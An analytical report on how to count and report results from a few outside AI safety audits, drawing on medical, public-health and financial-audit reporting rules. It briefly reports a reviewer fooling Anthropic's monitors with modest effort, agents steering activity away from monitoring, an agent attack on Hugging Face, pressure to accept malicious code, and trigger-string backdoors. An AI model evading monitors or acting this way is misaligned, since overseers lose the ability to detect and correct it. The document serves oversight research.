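In the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood estimated that only about 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, CNA reported. The denominator is the activity of OpenAI's internal AI agents that run on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. It excludes agents on weaker models and all customer activity.

The range of 75% to 94% expresses the reviewers' uncertainty about a single share, not a difference in how much each company monitored. CNA does not explain how the reviewers chose the two ends, so there is no basis for treating the range as a 95% confidence interval or inferring a sample size from it.

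The low end of the range, 75% coverage, leaves 25% of the traffic unmonitored, about four times the 6% left unmonitored at the high end, 94%.

The share of traffic eligible for monitoring also differs from the share of misbehaviour detected. If a monitor caught 90% of the misbehaviour in eligible traffic, and misbehaviour were equally common in all traffic, OpenAI would catch between 68% and 85% of it overall. The share would be lower if agents could steer their activity away from monitoring. The reviewers found weaknesses of that general kind, and the 75% to 94% estimate of eligible traffic does not account for them.

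METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI was already expanding it during the three-week review, so the estimate was probably out of date when the summary appeared on 22 October. The estimate is even weaker evidence about other companies, because we can't tell how much companies differ from data on only one.

### When a review counts as favourable

The share of reviews that were favourable depends on what counts as favourable, and METR's May 2026 review is hard to classify. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

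Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters because a single answer can decide whether a small survey's result is unanimous.

METR's reviews from March and May 2026 are both favourable if the reviewer only has to accept the stated risk level. At most one is favourable if the reviewer must also find the evidence adequate, and neither is if any substantial objection makes a review unfavourable. Each count is defensible, and the exact confidence intervals for 2 of 2, 1 of 2 and 0 of 2 (16% to 100%, 1% to 99% and 0% to 84%) do not help in choosing between the definitions.

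Reviews that search for weaknesses are even harder to score. METR's researcher at Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and it therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Both Anthropic and its critics could cite this review in their favor.

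A reviewer's agreement with a risk report also measures the report's accuracy more than the company's safety. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on the new document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer who agreed with both ratings would have given two favourable reviews while the risk rose. METR's website lists its reviews of that part of the August report (20 October) and of the part on automated research (5 November). Adding these to the earlier reviews would combine verdicts on different claims.

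### Three audits with 2, 10 and 30 failures

Counting failures avoids having to classify verdicts, but someone still has to combine the counts. For example, three hypothetical audits of 100 tests each might find 2, 10 and 30 failures.

Pooling treats all the tests as one sample, which gives 42 failures in 300 tests, or 14%. The interval is about 10% to 18%, or 1.96 standard errors on either side. This assumes every test had the same chance of failure. If that chance were 14%, an audit of 100 tests would find two failures or fewer only about four times in 100,000, so the three audits must have differed in more than luck. They may have used different methods, had different access or examined different systems.

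The alternative is to treat each audit as one trial, for the same reason that runs within one evaluation can be worth fewer independent trials than their number. There are then three observations: 2%, 10% and 30%. Their average is again 14%, and their standard deviation is 14.4 percentage points. The interval for the average is

$$14 \pm 4.30\times\frac{14.4}{\sqrt{3}} \;=\; 14 \pm 36 \text{ points}.$$

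The multiplier 4.30 comes from Student's *t* distribution and replaces 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only three values. The interval runs from −22% to 50%, but a failure rate cannot be negative. Repeating the calculation with the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every value between 0 and 100%, gives an interval of 0.2% to 81%.

More tests within each audit would widen the gap between the two intervals. With 10,000 tests per audit and the same three rates, the pooled interval would shrink to 14% plus or minus 0.4 points, while the interval based on audits would stay at plus or minus 36 points. The pooled interval applies only to the rate the same three audits would find if they repeated their tests in the same proportions, so a claim about audits in general needs the wider interval.

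### Random-effects analysis

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine clinical trials. Random-effects analysis, their usual solution, splits each observed rate into three parts:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad \text{Var}(u_i)=\tau^2, \qquad \text{Var}(e_i)=v_i.$$

Here *yᵢ* is the rate that audit *i* found, μ is the average rate over all audits of this kind, *uᵢ* is how far the audit's true rate is from that average, and *eᵢ* is chance error within the audit. The between-audit standard deviation is τ. Each audit gets a weight of 1/(*vᵢ* + τ²). If τ is zero, audits with small chance errors dominate the average. If τ is large, all audits count almost equally, because even a very precise audit provides information about only one value of *uᵢ*.

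Estimating τ is difficult. *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (DerSimonian and Laird, 1986) introduced the method that became standard. Applied to the three invented audits, it gives a τ of 11.7 points and an average of 13.4%, with an interval of about 0% to 27%. A simpler method takes the variance of the three observed rates, 208, and subtracts the average variance that chance within audits would produce, about 11. With the same data, this gives a τ of 14.0 points, about a fifth higher.

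The interval of 0% to 27% is too narrow because it treats the estimate of τ as the true value. The later Hartung-Knapp correction uses the *t* distribution and gives 13.4% plus or minus 35 points. That is almost the same result as the simple calculation with three observations, so the more elaborate model adds very little.

The next table shows how quickly the problem eases with more audits, if the observed standard deviation stays at 14.4 points and true rates follow a bell curve.

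| Number of audits | Multiplier used in place of 1.96 | Interval for the average | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ± 130 points | 0.4 to 32 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 36 points | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 18 points | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 10 points | 0.7 to 1.8 |

With two audits, the formula gives an interval wider than the whole scale. Gonnermann, Framke and colleagues (2015) examined that case in *No Solution Yet for Combining Two Independent Studies in the Presence of Heterogeneity* and reached the conclusion stated in its title. In *Methods for Evidence Synthesis in the Case of Very Few Studies*, Bender, Friede and colleagues (2018) conclude that nobody can reliably estimate the variation between only two to four studies, and that the Hartung-Knapp method allows for this properly but has very low power.

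A Bayesian analysis can use outside knowledge about how much audits usually differ. With three audits, however, the result depends heavily on that knowledge, and there are few completed, comparable audits to get it from.

Sometimes the average is not worth estimating. If the audit with 30 failures included access to internal records and the other two did not, the 14% average would describe an audit with one-third of that access, which nobody carried out. A company's managers should instead ask what the auditors found in the records.

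### Which reviews happen and which become public

Random-effects analysis assumes that the available audits represent a wider population, but selective publication breaks this assumption. If half of all reviews are favourable, and unfavourable ones are half as likely to be published, then out of every 100 reviews the public sees up to 50 favourable and 25 unfavourable, which makes 67% of the published reviews favourable.

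In general, let θ be the true share of favourable reviews, *s* the share among published ones, and *r* the chance that an unfavourable review appears divided by the chance that a favourable one does. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{r}\times\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

More reviews do not correct the error. With 200 favourable reviews among 300 published ones, the Wilson interval is 61% to 72%, which excludes the true value of 50%.

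Selection can also begin before the review. Suppose companies whose reviews would turn out badly agree to them a third as often as others. The two effects multiply, so the odds that a published review is favourable rise from 1:1 to 6:1, which means 86% of published reviews are favourable.

The terms of access affect *r*. Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval before they publish, but those in the middle tier do not. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, may also state publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. In the OpenAI monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not disclose those redactions on their own.

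Under Apollo's more specific agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

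Redactions can hide the reasons for a published conclusion. After METR studied Anthropic's rate of progress, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping competitors speed up, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also wrote that METR formed its conclusions with complete independence. Scripps News reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

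None of this shows that a company has suppressed an unfavourable review, and selection can also make companies look worse than they are. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face when the inquiry began, so counting only inquiries of that kind would give too bleak a picture of AI companies. Nobody can estimate *r* from published reviews alone, because that requires knowing how many reviews ended without publication. METR has tested some public models, such as DeepSeek-R1, without needing the developer's consent or involvement, but outsiders cannot examine internal material that way.

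### Depth instead of numbers

One reply to these difficulties is that audits should be judged by how deeply the auditors could look, not counted. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to express this depth. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that should still work if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A reader who knows an audit's level knows roughly how hard it would have been to miss a serious problem, which a count of favourable reviews does not show.

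Suppose one deep audit would detect a certain fault 90% of the time and a shallow one 20% of the time. Five independent shallow audits would together detect it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and it would take 11 to do better than the deep audit. If the fault lies in records that shallow auditors never see, no number of shallow audits would find it.

However, the levels describe an audit's access and methods, which do not by themselves establish its detection rate. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, three people had six days on site and more material than they could read. They said they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Positive controls are still the direct way to find out what an audit of a given depth misses. A deep audit of one company also does not show what the same auditors would find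 at another.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also object to counting tests, arguing that some safety claims cannot be verified by observing behaviour, however many tests anyone runs. For example, a model might misbehave only when it receives a particular string of eight random letters and digits. There are about 218 trillion possible strings, so a billion random attempts would have about a 1 in 218,000 chance of finding the right one. By the rule of three, a billion clean results would put the share of strings that trigger misbehaviour below three in a billion, but a person who knows the string could trigger it every time.

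Apollo's work at OpenAI will test four claims. The first, that strong evaluations and red teaming do not get models to subvert their safeguards, is the only one that depends mainly on behavioural tests. The second and third are that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them. Both concern past events, so Apollo needs training data and records of use to check them. The fourth is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion, and testing it requires examples known to contain such reasoning. Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, so an attempt at subversion outside those periods would not appear in the records it receives.

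## How health statistics, medicine and financial auditing report small numbers

For decades, health agencies have reported on diseases that affect a few people a year, doctors have described single patients, and the US audit regulator has published findings from a small share of all audits. Each field has its own rules for wording such results. To compare these rules, suppose that five outside reviews of an AI company have been published and four were favourable.

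### When US health statisticians withhold a percentage

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), a US federal agency, publishes thousands of percentages in tables that often have no room for confidence intervals. Readers cannot tell from such a table which percentages are reliable, so the agency decides for them. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the rule for all NCHS publications.

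The National Center for Health Statistics requires a percentage to have a denominator of at least 30. In surveys that sample people in clusters, the effective sample size (the number of people divided by the design effect) must also be at least 30. The agency then computes the exact 95% confidence interval. It suppresses the percentage if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide, and can normally print it if the interval is no wider than 5 points. Between those limits, it suppresses any percentage whose interval is wider than 130% of the percentage itself. In the agency's report *Health, United States*, an asterisk replaces each suppressed figure.

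Four favourable reviews out of five fail at the first step. They would also fail the second, because the exact interval runs from 28% to 99%, a width of 71 points. The same 80% rate would still narrowly fail with 24 of 30 reviews, where the interval is 61% to 92%, but would pass with 28 of 35.

Several results from AI testing would fare as follows.

| Result | Exact 95% interval | Outcome under the NCHS standard |
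|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 audit teams found the hidden objective | 19% to 99% | Suppress (denominator under 30) |
| 6 of 10 simulated network attacks finished | 26% to 88% | Suppress (denominator under 30) |
| 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs with unsanctioned actions | 0.1% to 15% | Suppress (interval about five times as wide as the rate) |
| 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions | 10% to 36% | Print, if the runs were independent |
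| 18 of 1,000 random attacks universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% to 2.8% | Print |
| 0 of 1,000 random attacks universal on Claude Fable 5 | 0% to 0.4% | Send to a statistical reviewer |

The Mythos 5 result passes only because the calculation doesn't adjust for clustering. If clustering cut the effective sample to about eight runs, the agency would suppress the result.

An estimate of zero goes to a reviewer because it can be important information about a rare condition, but the usual formulas don't work for it. The reviewer checks the estimate and its interval before deciding whether to print them. Survey estimates with fewer than eight degrees of freedom also go to review. As a rule of thumb, the degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus the number of strata, the groups into which statisticians sort the clusters before sampling. With fewer than eight, the estimated variance is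 so uncertain that its standard error is at least half its size. The invented chatbot that refused in 194 of 200 attempts has an effective sample size of 34, which is enough, but its four teams give only three degrees of freedom, so the result would at best go to a reviewer.

### A percentage that passes while its complement fails

A percentage can fail the test of relative width even when its complement passes. In a national survey from 2013–2014, 2.0% of Black children aged 8 to 17 had elevated blood pressure, with an interval of 0.3% to 6.4%. The 2.0% fails because the interval's width is three times the estimate. The other 98% had normal or borderline blood pressure, and that figure passes easily because the same width is small compared with 98%. The agency prints the percentage that passes, with a footnote that its complement may be unreliable.

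This matters for safety claims because developers tend to quote the large percentage. If the chatbot's 200 attempts were independent, the interval would be 5.3 points wide. The 97% refusal rate would pass, but the 3% failure rate would not, since 5.3 is 177% of 3. A reader of the 97% figure could think the failure rate is known more precisely than it is, when it could plausibly be 1% or 6%. The rule therefore needs the footnote to work for AI tests.

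### Who can make an exception

In short reports, where analysts examine each figure, the agency can print an estimate that fails the standard. The analyst has to justify it to a clearance official, and the estimate needs a footnote marking it as unreliable. With such an exception, a report could give "80%" for the five reviews, ideally next to its interval.

Parker (2022), in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, told the agency's scientific advisers that the 2017 standard had generally led to more published estimates than the earlier criteria. Those criteria relied on the relative standard error, which becomes very large when a percentage is near zero. In the same blood pressure survey, the estimate for non-Hispanic white children was 0.5%, with a standard error more than half that size. The old criteria would have marked it as unreliable, but the 2017 standard allows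 it to be published because its interval is only 1.6 points wide.

The agency must follow the standard in its own publications. For outside researchers who use its data, the agency's guidance in *Reliability of Estimates* presents the standard as one set of guidelines to consider.

### Rates based on few events

Some rates can exceed 100% because one person can visit a hospital several times in a year, just as one AI agent can take several unsanctioned actions in one run. For such rates, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023) requires at least ten events and a 95% confidence interval no wider than 160% of the estimate.

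For births and deaths, the agency had previously required at least 20 events. If events occur independently, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so halving the minimum to 10 raised the largest acceptable standard error from about 22% of the estimate to about 32%. Parker and colleagues point out that the new maximum is close to the 30% limit the agency had long used elsewhere.

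The AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, a count that falls between the two thresholds. The old rule would have suppressed the rate of 0.16 actions per run, but the new one allows it because the interval for 19 independent events is about 11 to 30, a width equal to 96% of the estimate. The actions were not independent, though, and neither threshold measures how much that affects the rate's reliability.

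State health departments also set minimum counts, partly to protect privacy. In a small town, a table showing two cases of a disease may identify the patients. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) therefore tell staff who prepare confidential data to suppress counts from one to nine, along with any rates calculated from them. Staff must also hide other figures if a reader could use them to recover a suppressed one by subtraction. For the five reviews, this rule would remove the counts of four and one and the 80% rate. AI systems have no medical records to protect, so privacy is a poor reason to suppress these figures, although audits can contain personal data and trade secrets.

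The Washington State Department of Health's *DOH Data Presentation for the Public* directs staff to print a zero with an interval from 0 to 3/*n*, which is the rule of three.

### Counts instead of percentages in medical journals

Medical journals usually have room for the counts used to calculate a percentage. The best-known guidelines for reporting them are SAMPL (Statistical Analyses and Methods in the Published Literature), which Thomas Lang and Douglas Altman published in 2013. SAMPL calls for the numerator and denominator of every percentage.

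*Summarizing Data*, a chapter of Lang and Secic's 2006 manual *How to Report Statistics in Medicine*, recommends at most one decimal place in percentages for samples above 100, whole percentages for samples below 100, and counts instead of percentages for samples below about 20. Their reason is that a percentage can be much larger than the number it represents. A success rate of 20% describes both 1 patient in 5 and 1,000 in 5,000. They also illustrate the problem with a joke about an experiment that reports results for only three rats as percentages.

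Under this rule, a writer would print "four of the five reviews were favourable" instead of "80%", which gives the same rate and also shows how little evidence there is. Readers would also not have to work backwards from a figure such as 29.2% to guess how many runs a laboratory had carried out.

Lang and Secic call their cutoff of 20 "reasonable but arbitrary". Indrayan (2020), in *Reporting of Basic Statistical Methods in Biomedical Journals*, proposes a revision of SAMPL that also reserves percentages for samples of 20 or more. For groups of four or fewer, Indrayan would report the original values instead of means and medians. The proposal allows percentages one decimal place for samples below 100 and two for samples above 100, which is more precision than Lang and Secic accept. Neither SAMPL nor Indrayan's revision came from a formal consensus process.

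Two of Indrayan's other items address errors that reporting a count does not correct. The first is that researchers should state which population they want to describe and how they selected the sample. The second is that they should label as exploratory any analysis they chose after seeing the data. The second item would apply to the fortyfold difference between Models A and B if the institute picked those two models because of their search times.

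Journals cannot rely on guidelines alone. The 2006 manual warned researchers not to use the standard error of the mean to describe how much their data vary. Indrayan cites a check of 441 articles published in three leading cardiovascular journals in 2012, which found that 64% used that statistic inappropriately. A study can also follow reporting guidelines and still be unsound. *Basic Statistical Reporting for Articles Published in Biomedical Journals*, the EQUATOR Network's entry for SAMPL, explains that readers can use such guidelines to judge how well a study is reported, not how well it was designed. Similarly, a result of "four of five" can be reported perfectly even if all five reviews were superficial.

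### Single cases and missing trials

Doctors also publish accounts of one patient, for example someone who had an unexpected reaction to a drug. The CARE guidelines for these case reports set no minimum sample size. They call for the words "case report" in the title so that readers can tell it covers a single case. They also call for the patient's history, the timeline, the treatment and the outcome, along with a discussion of the strengths and limitations of the approach taken.

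This format suits deep AI audits better than a percentage does. Each of the five reviews would become a labelled account of what the team examined and found. A reader could see, for example, that only the team behind the unfavourable review had access to internal records. Someone could still collect the five case reports and calculate 80%, but the differences between them would make the calculation look odd.

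Readers cannot learn about unpublished reviews from a count or a label. Medicine addresses this problem through trial registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public register before the first patient joins, as a condition of publication. Researchers state in the entry what they plan to measure, which makes it harder to switch to a more flattering outcome later. US law also requires sponsors to register most drug and device trials and post their results, usually within a year of completion, but it exempts the earliest trials of new drugs. Many sponsors have posted results late or not at all.

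The register shows that a trial began even when its results are missing. Suppose it listed eight reviews of the AI company and only the five had reported, four of them favourably. The favourable share of all eight would be between 4 of 8 (50%) and 7 of 8 (88%), depending on the missing three. A confidence interval for 4 of 5 does not give that range. A register works as well for eight reviews as for 800.

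### How the US audit regulator chooses what to inspect

Financial auditing is the closest of these fields to AI auditing, since outsiders check a company's claims against its internal records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 of these companies, and most other firms at least once every three years.

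Inspectors examine only some of a firm's audits, and usually only parts of each. They choose most of the audits by risk, looking for complicated accounting, troubled industries or earlier problems, and add some at random. The firm has no say in the choice. In a typical serious deficiency, the firm gave its opinion on a company's accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct.

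The PCAOB warns in its inspection reports that the selected audits do not necessarily represent all of a firm's work, and that the findings apply only to the parts the inspectors reviewed. For example, a hypothetical firm has 100 audits, of which 20 are risky and 80 are ordinary. If half of the risky audits and a tenth of the ordinary ones are deficient, the firm's true deficiency rate is 18%, compared with 50% among the risky audits alone.

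| Choice of 20 audits | Deficient audits found, on average | Apparent deficiency rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 risky and 4 ordinary | 8.4 | 42% |
| 20 at random | 3.6 | 18% |

Risk-based selection finds more than twice as many deficient audits, which is what a regulator with few inspectors needs. Random selection gives the right rate on average. It is possible to recover the rate from the first design if inspectors choose at random within each group and weight the results by the size of the group:

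$$\hat\theta = 0.2\,\hat p_{\text{risky}} + 0.8\,\hat p_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

However, four-fifths of the weight then falls on four ordinary audits. The standard error of the estimate is about 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for 20 audits chosen at random.

An inspector following the PCAOB's practice could report that four of the five reviews examined had no serious deficiencies, and warn that this rate does not apply to other reviews. The PCAOB favors audits it considers risky, so its raw rates probably make firms look worse than they are, but AI developers choose or approve most of their reviewers, which could make their results look better. An inquiry after an incident, such as the one into the attack on Hugging Face, is closer to a risk-based inspection.

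Some health statisticians withhold a rate because of selection bias. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* (2024), an analyst who knows that a survey sample is probably biased should say so, and may sometimes have to replace the figure with "not available due to selection bias".

### One result under seven rules

| Rule | What a writer could print about the five reviews |
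|---|---|
| NCHS, large table | An asterisk |
| NCHS, approved exception in a short report | 80%, with a footnote that the figure is unreliable |
| Arkansas, confidential data | Neither the counts nor the percentage |
| Lang and Secic | Four of the five reviews were favourable |
| CARE | Five separate accounts, each labelled as a single case |
| Trial registration | Five of eight registered reviews have reported, four of them favourably |
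| PCAOB | Four of the five reviews examined had no serious deficiency, which is not a rate for other reviews |

### What suppression can hide

In June 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control reported that five previously healthy young men in Los Angeles had developed a rare pneumonia. It was the first medical report of the disease now known as AIDS. A rule requiring at least ten events would have kept those cases out of a table of rates. The limit on interval width would also have excluded them, because the interval for five independent events runs from 1.6 to 11.7, a width of about 200% of the estimate.

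The five cases were still strong evidence, because doctors expected almost none. If the expected number had been 0.1 (an invented figure), five or more would occur by chance about once in 13 million times. A minimum count protects readers from an imprecise rate, but even a small count may justify a warning about a new hazard if it contrasts with what people expected. An AI agent pressuring a stranger into accepting malicious code is such a hazard, and a developer should not be able to leave it out of a report because it happened only once.

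The thresholds are also partly conventional. The North Carolina Division of Public Health's *What Is Data Suppression?* notes that some programmes suppress counts below 50, others below ten and others below five. The evidence does not change sharply between 19 events and 20, or between 24 of 30 and 28 of 35. A fixed threshold is still useful because it stops an organisation from deciding case by case that its favourable results are reliable and its unfavourable ones are not. This works less well if the same organisation grants the exceptions. At NCHS, analysts need a clearance official's agreement for an exception. A developer that writes its own safety report may have no such official who is free to refuse.

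### Which rules suit AI audits

The NCHS standard works well for tests inside an audit, where researchers can run more trials. Its exact interval and corrections for clustering are easy to calculate if a laboratory publishes results for each scenario or team. A minimum sample of 30 is less useful for whole audits. METR took part in eight outside reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. At that pace, 30 reviews would take more than four years, and the last would examine very different models from the first. NCHS sometimes combines years or groups to reach an adequate sample, but combining these reviews would mix different questions, companies and levels of access.

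For so few audits, it makes more sense to suppress the percentage than the result. Lang and Secic advise reporting the count instead, which takes no more space. The CARE format preserves the details that make one audit informative, including a single serious fault. Registration and the PCAOB's warning about selection address bias, which more audits of the same kind would not remove. Registration would be the hardest to adopt, because developers would have to disclose a review before they knew its outcome. Journals also lack the power over AI companies that they have over medical researchers, since a company can publish on its own website.

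## How to report rates from a few AI audits

AI developers and testers have their own reporting guidance, most of it published since July 2025. Little of it is compulsory, and most of it covers automated tests with many questions rather than a handful of audits.

### Binding duties and voluntary advice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act is binding on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, note that the law names no particular academic test, and they interpret it as calling for reproducible records of what a provider measured, how, and with what uncertainty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code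 of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign can show compliance by other means.

Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires signatories' model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A test has internal validity if it supports the conclusion drawn about the system under test conditions, and external validity if the result also holds in real use. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models, unless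 the model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The lighter tests that companies run during development need not meet Appendix 3.

### What the advice asks of small samples

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Version 1 dates from August 2025 and was still in use in October, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with it.

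STREAM asks for the number of test questions, the exact model version and a measure of uncertainty. A report gets full credit for uncertainty only if it also gives the number of runs. Developers should also state what results would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an outside body and publish that body's statement.

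However, STREAM sets no minimum sample for a model's score and lets the evaluator choose the uncertainty measure. A report could therefore comply by printing "75%, with an interval of 33% to 117%", even though a rate can't exceed 100%. STREAM's invented example has a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, which is two standard errors on either side of the mean. The *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of runs, gives 41.4% to 53.2%. The difference is small with ten runs, but with three runs and the same standard deviation, STREAM's method would give a margin of about 9 points, while the *t* distribution would give 20.

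The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two voluntary documents in early 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored by software. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the International Network was still citing the draft in July.

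The companion report, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions asked, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different confidence intervals. In Miller's example of 25 scenarios run five times each, the standard error is 6.8 points for the wider population but 3.7 points for those 25 scenarios. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

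NIST favours generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j, \qquad d_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *d*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and often got narrower intervals than simpler methods gave. If audits take the place of questions, σ becomes the variation between audits, which nobody can estimate well from three or four of them. The distinction between the two targets is still useful, and it matches the one that Chouldechova and colleagues draw between descriptive and inferential claims.

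The International Network, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, advises outside evaluators to check that a benchmark has enough questions to detect the differences they care about. Its guidance does not cover red-team testing, tests of how AI agents behave, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or the interpretation of results. A red-team review made up of five campaigns therefore falls outside the stated scope of this guidance, as well as that of STREAM and both NIST documents.

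### Kaur's template with five cases

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for red-team reviews that find nothing. Testers complete it once for each model and category of harm. The table groups the fields and shows what a reviewer could enter if five expert teams each ran one campaign against a chatbot and none got a forbidden answer.

| Group | Fields | Entries for five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
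| Count and unit | Harm category, procedure, trial unit, sample size, event count | All five: the unit is the campaign, and the count is 0 of 5 |
| Dependence | Responses per prompt, correlation within clusters, effective sample size | The first from records, the others only with an assumed correlation |
| Bounds | Exact upper bound, bound adjusted for clustering, smallest detectable effect, power | All but the adjusted bound, which needs the assumed correlation |
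| Positive control | Success rate on faulty models, success rate on acceptable models, discrimination per trial, likelihood ratio | None, unless the teams also attacked models of known quality |
| Licensed claim | Evidence threshold, claim supported, match with real use, consistency across rewordings, success of new attacks, whether the harm is too rare to test for | The first two and the last; the other three need more tests |

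The reviewer can fill 12 fields from records and stated judgements. Three more require an assumed correlation, four require control models, and three require further testing.

The unit counted matters most when testers sample several responses to one prompt. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the rate per response.

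The template's formula for the effective sample size, *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], is easy to misapply here. If *m* is the number of responses per prompt, *n* must be the total number of responses. With an invented correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 1,640 responses are worth about 547 independent ones. Entering the 328 prompts as *n* would give 109, which is too low because counting prompts already removes the repetition and the formula removes it again.

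If the teams' results are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate of campaigns similar to these five is 45%. The reviewer can't estimate the correlation between teams from five identical results and has to assume one. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from cluster to cluster. If all five teams belong to one cluster, the bound rises to 54% with a correlation of 0.1 and to 82% with a correlation of 0.5. The reviewer can also calculate that five independent campaigns have at least an 80% chance of finding a weakness only if it lets at least 28% of campaigns succeed.

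The positive-control fields have the largest effect on how informative the result is. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, as in Kaur's example, and would also succeed against 10% of acceptable ones, five independent failures divide the odds that the tested model is unsafe by 59,049. If it would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failures divide those odds by only 7.6. A reviewer without control models cannot tell which case applies. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models with known faults but almost never report how often their testers break them.

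Without those rates, the five campaigns support only the upper bound. Twenty-two fields are also too many for a public summary. An outside reader would learn most of what matters from the trial unit, the two counts, the bound and the success rate on a positive control.

### How often disclosures can be checked

Developers rarely publish even these basics. In a preliminary look at nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful output. No document gave the information needed to correct for clustering.

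Kaur does not say how many results the nine documents contain, so the "one result" has no denominator. Counting documents, 0 of 9 gives an exact interval of 0% to 34%. Documents from the same company probably resemble each other, and if each company counts once, 0 of 4 gives an interval of 0% to 60%. Kaur also doesn't explain how the documents were chosen. They date from 2023 to May 2025, so all of them came out before STREAM.

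*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability in 16 public documents from 12 model developers. Only 21% of the claims, which works out to 13, could be directly verified from the information released with them. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the test materials.

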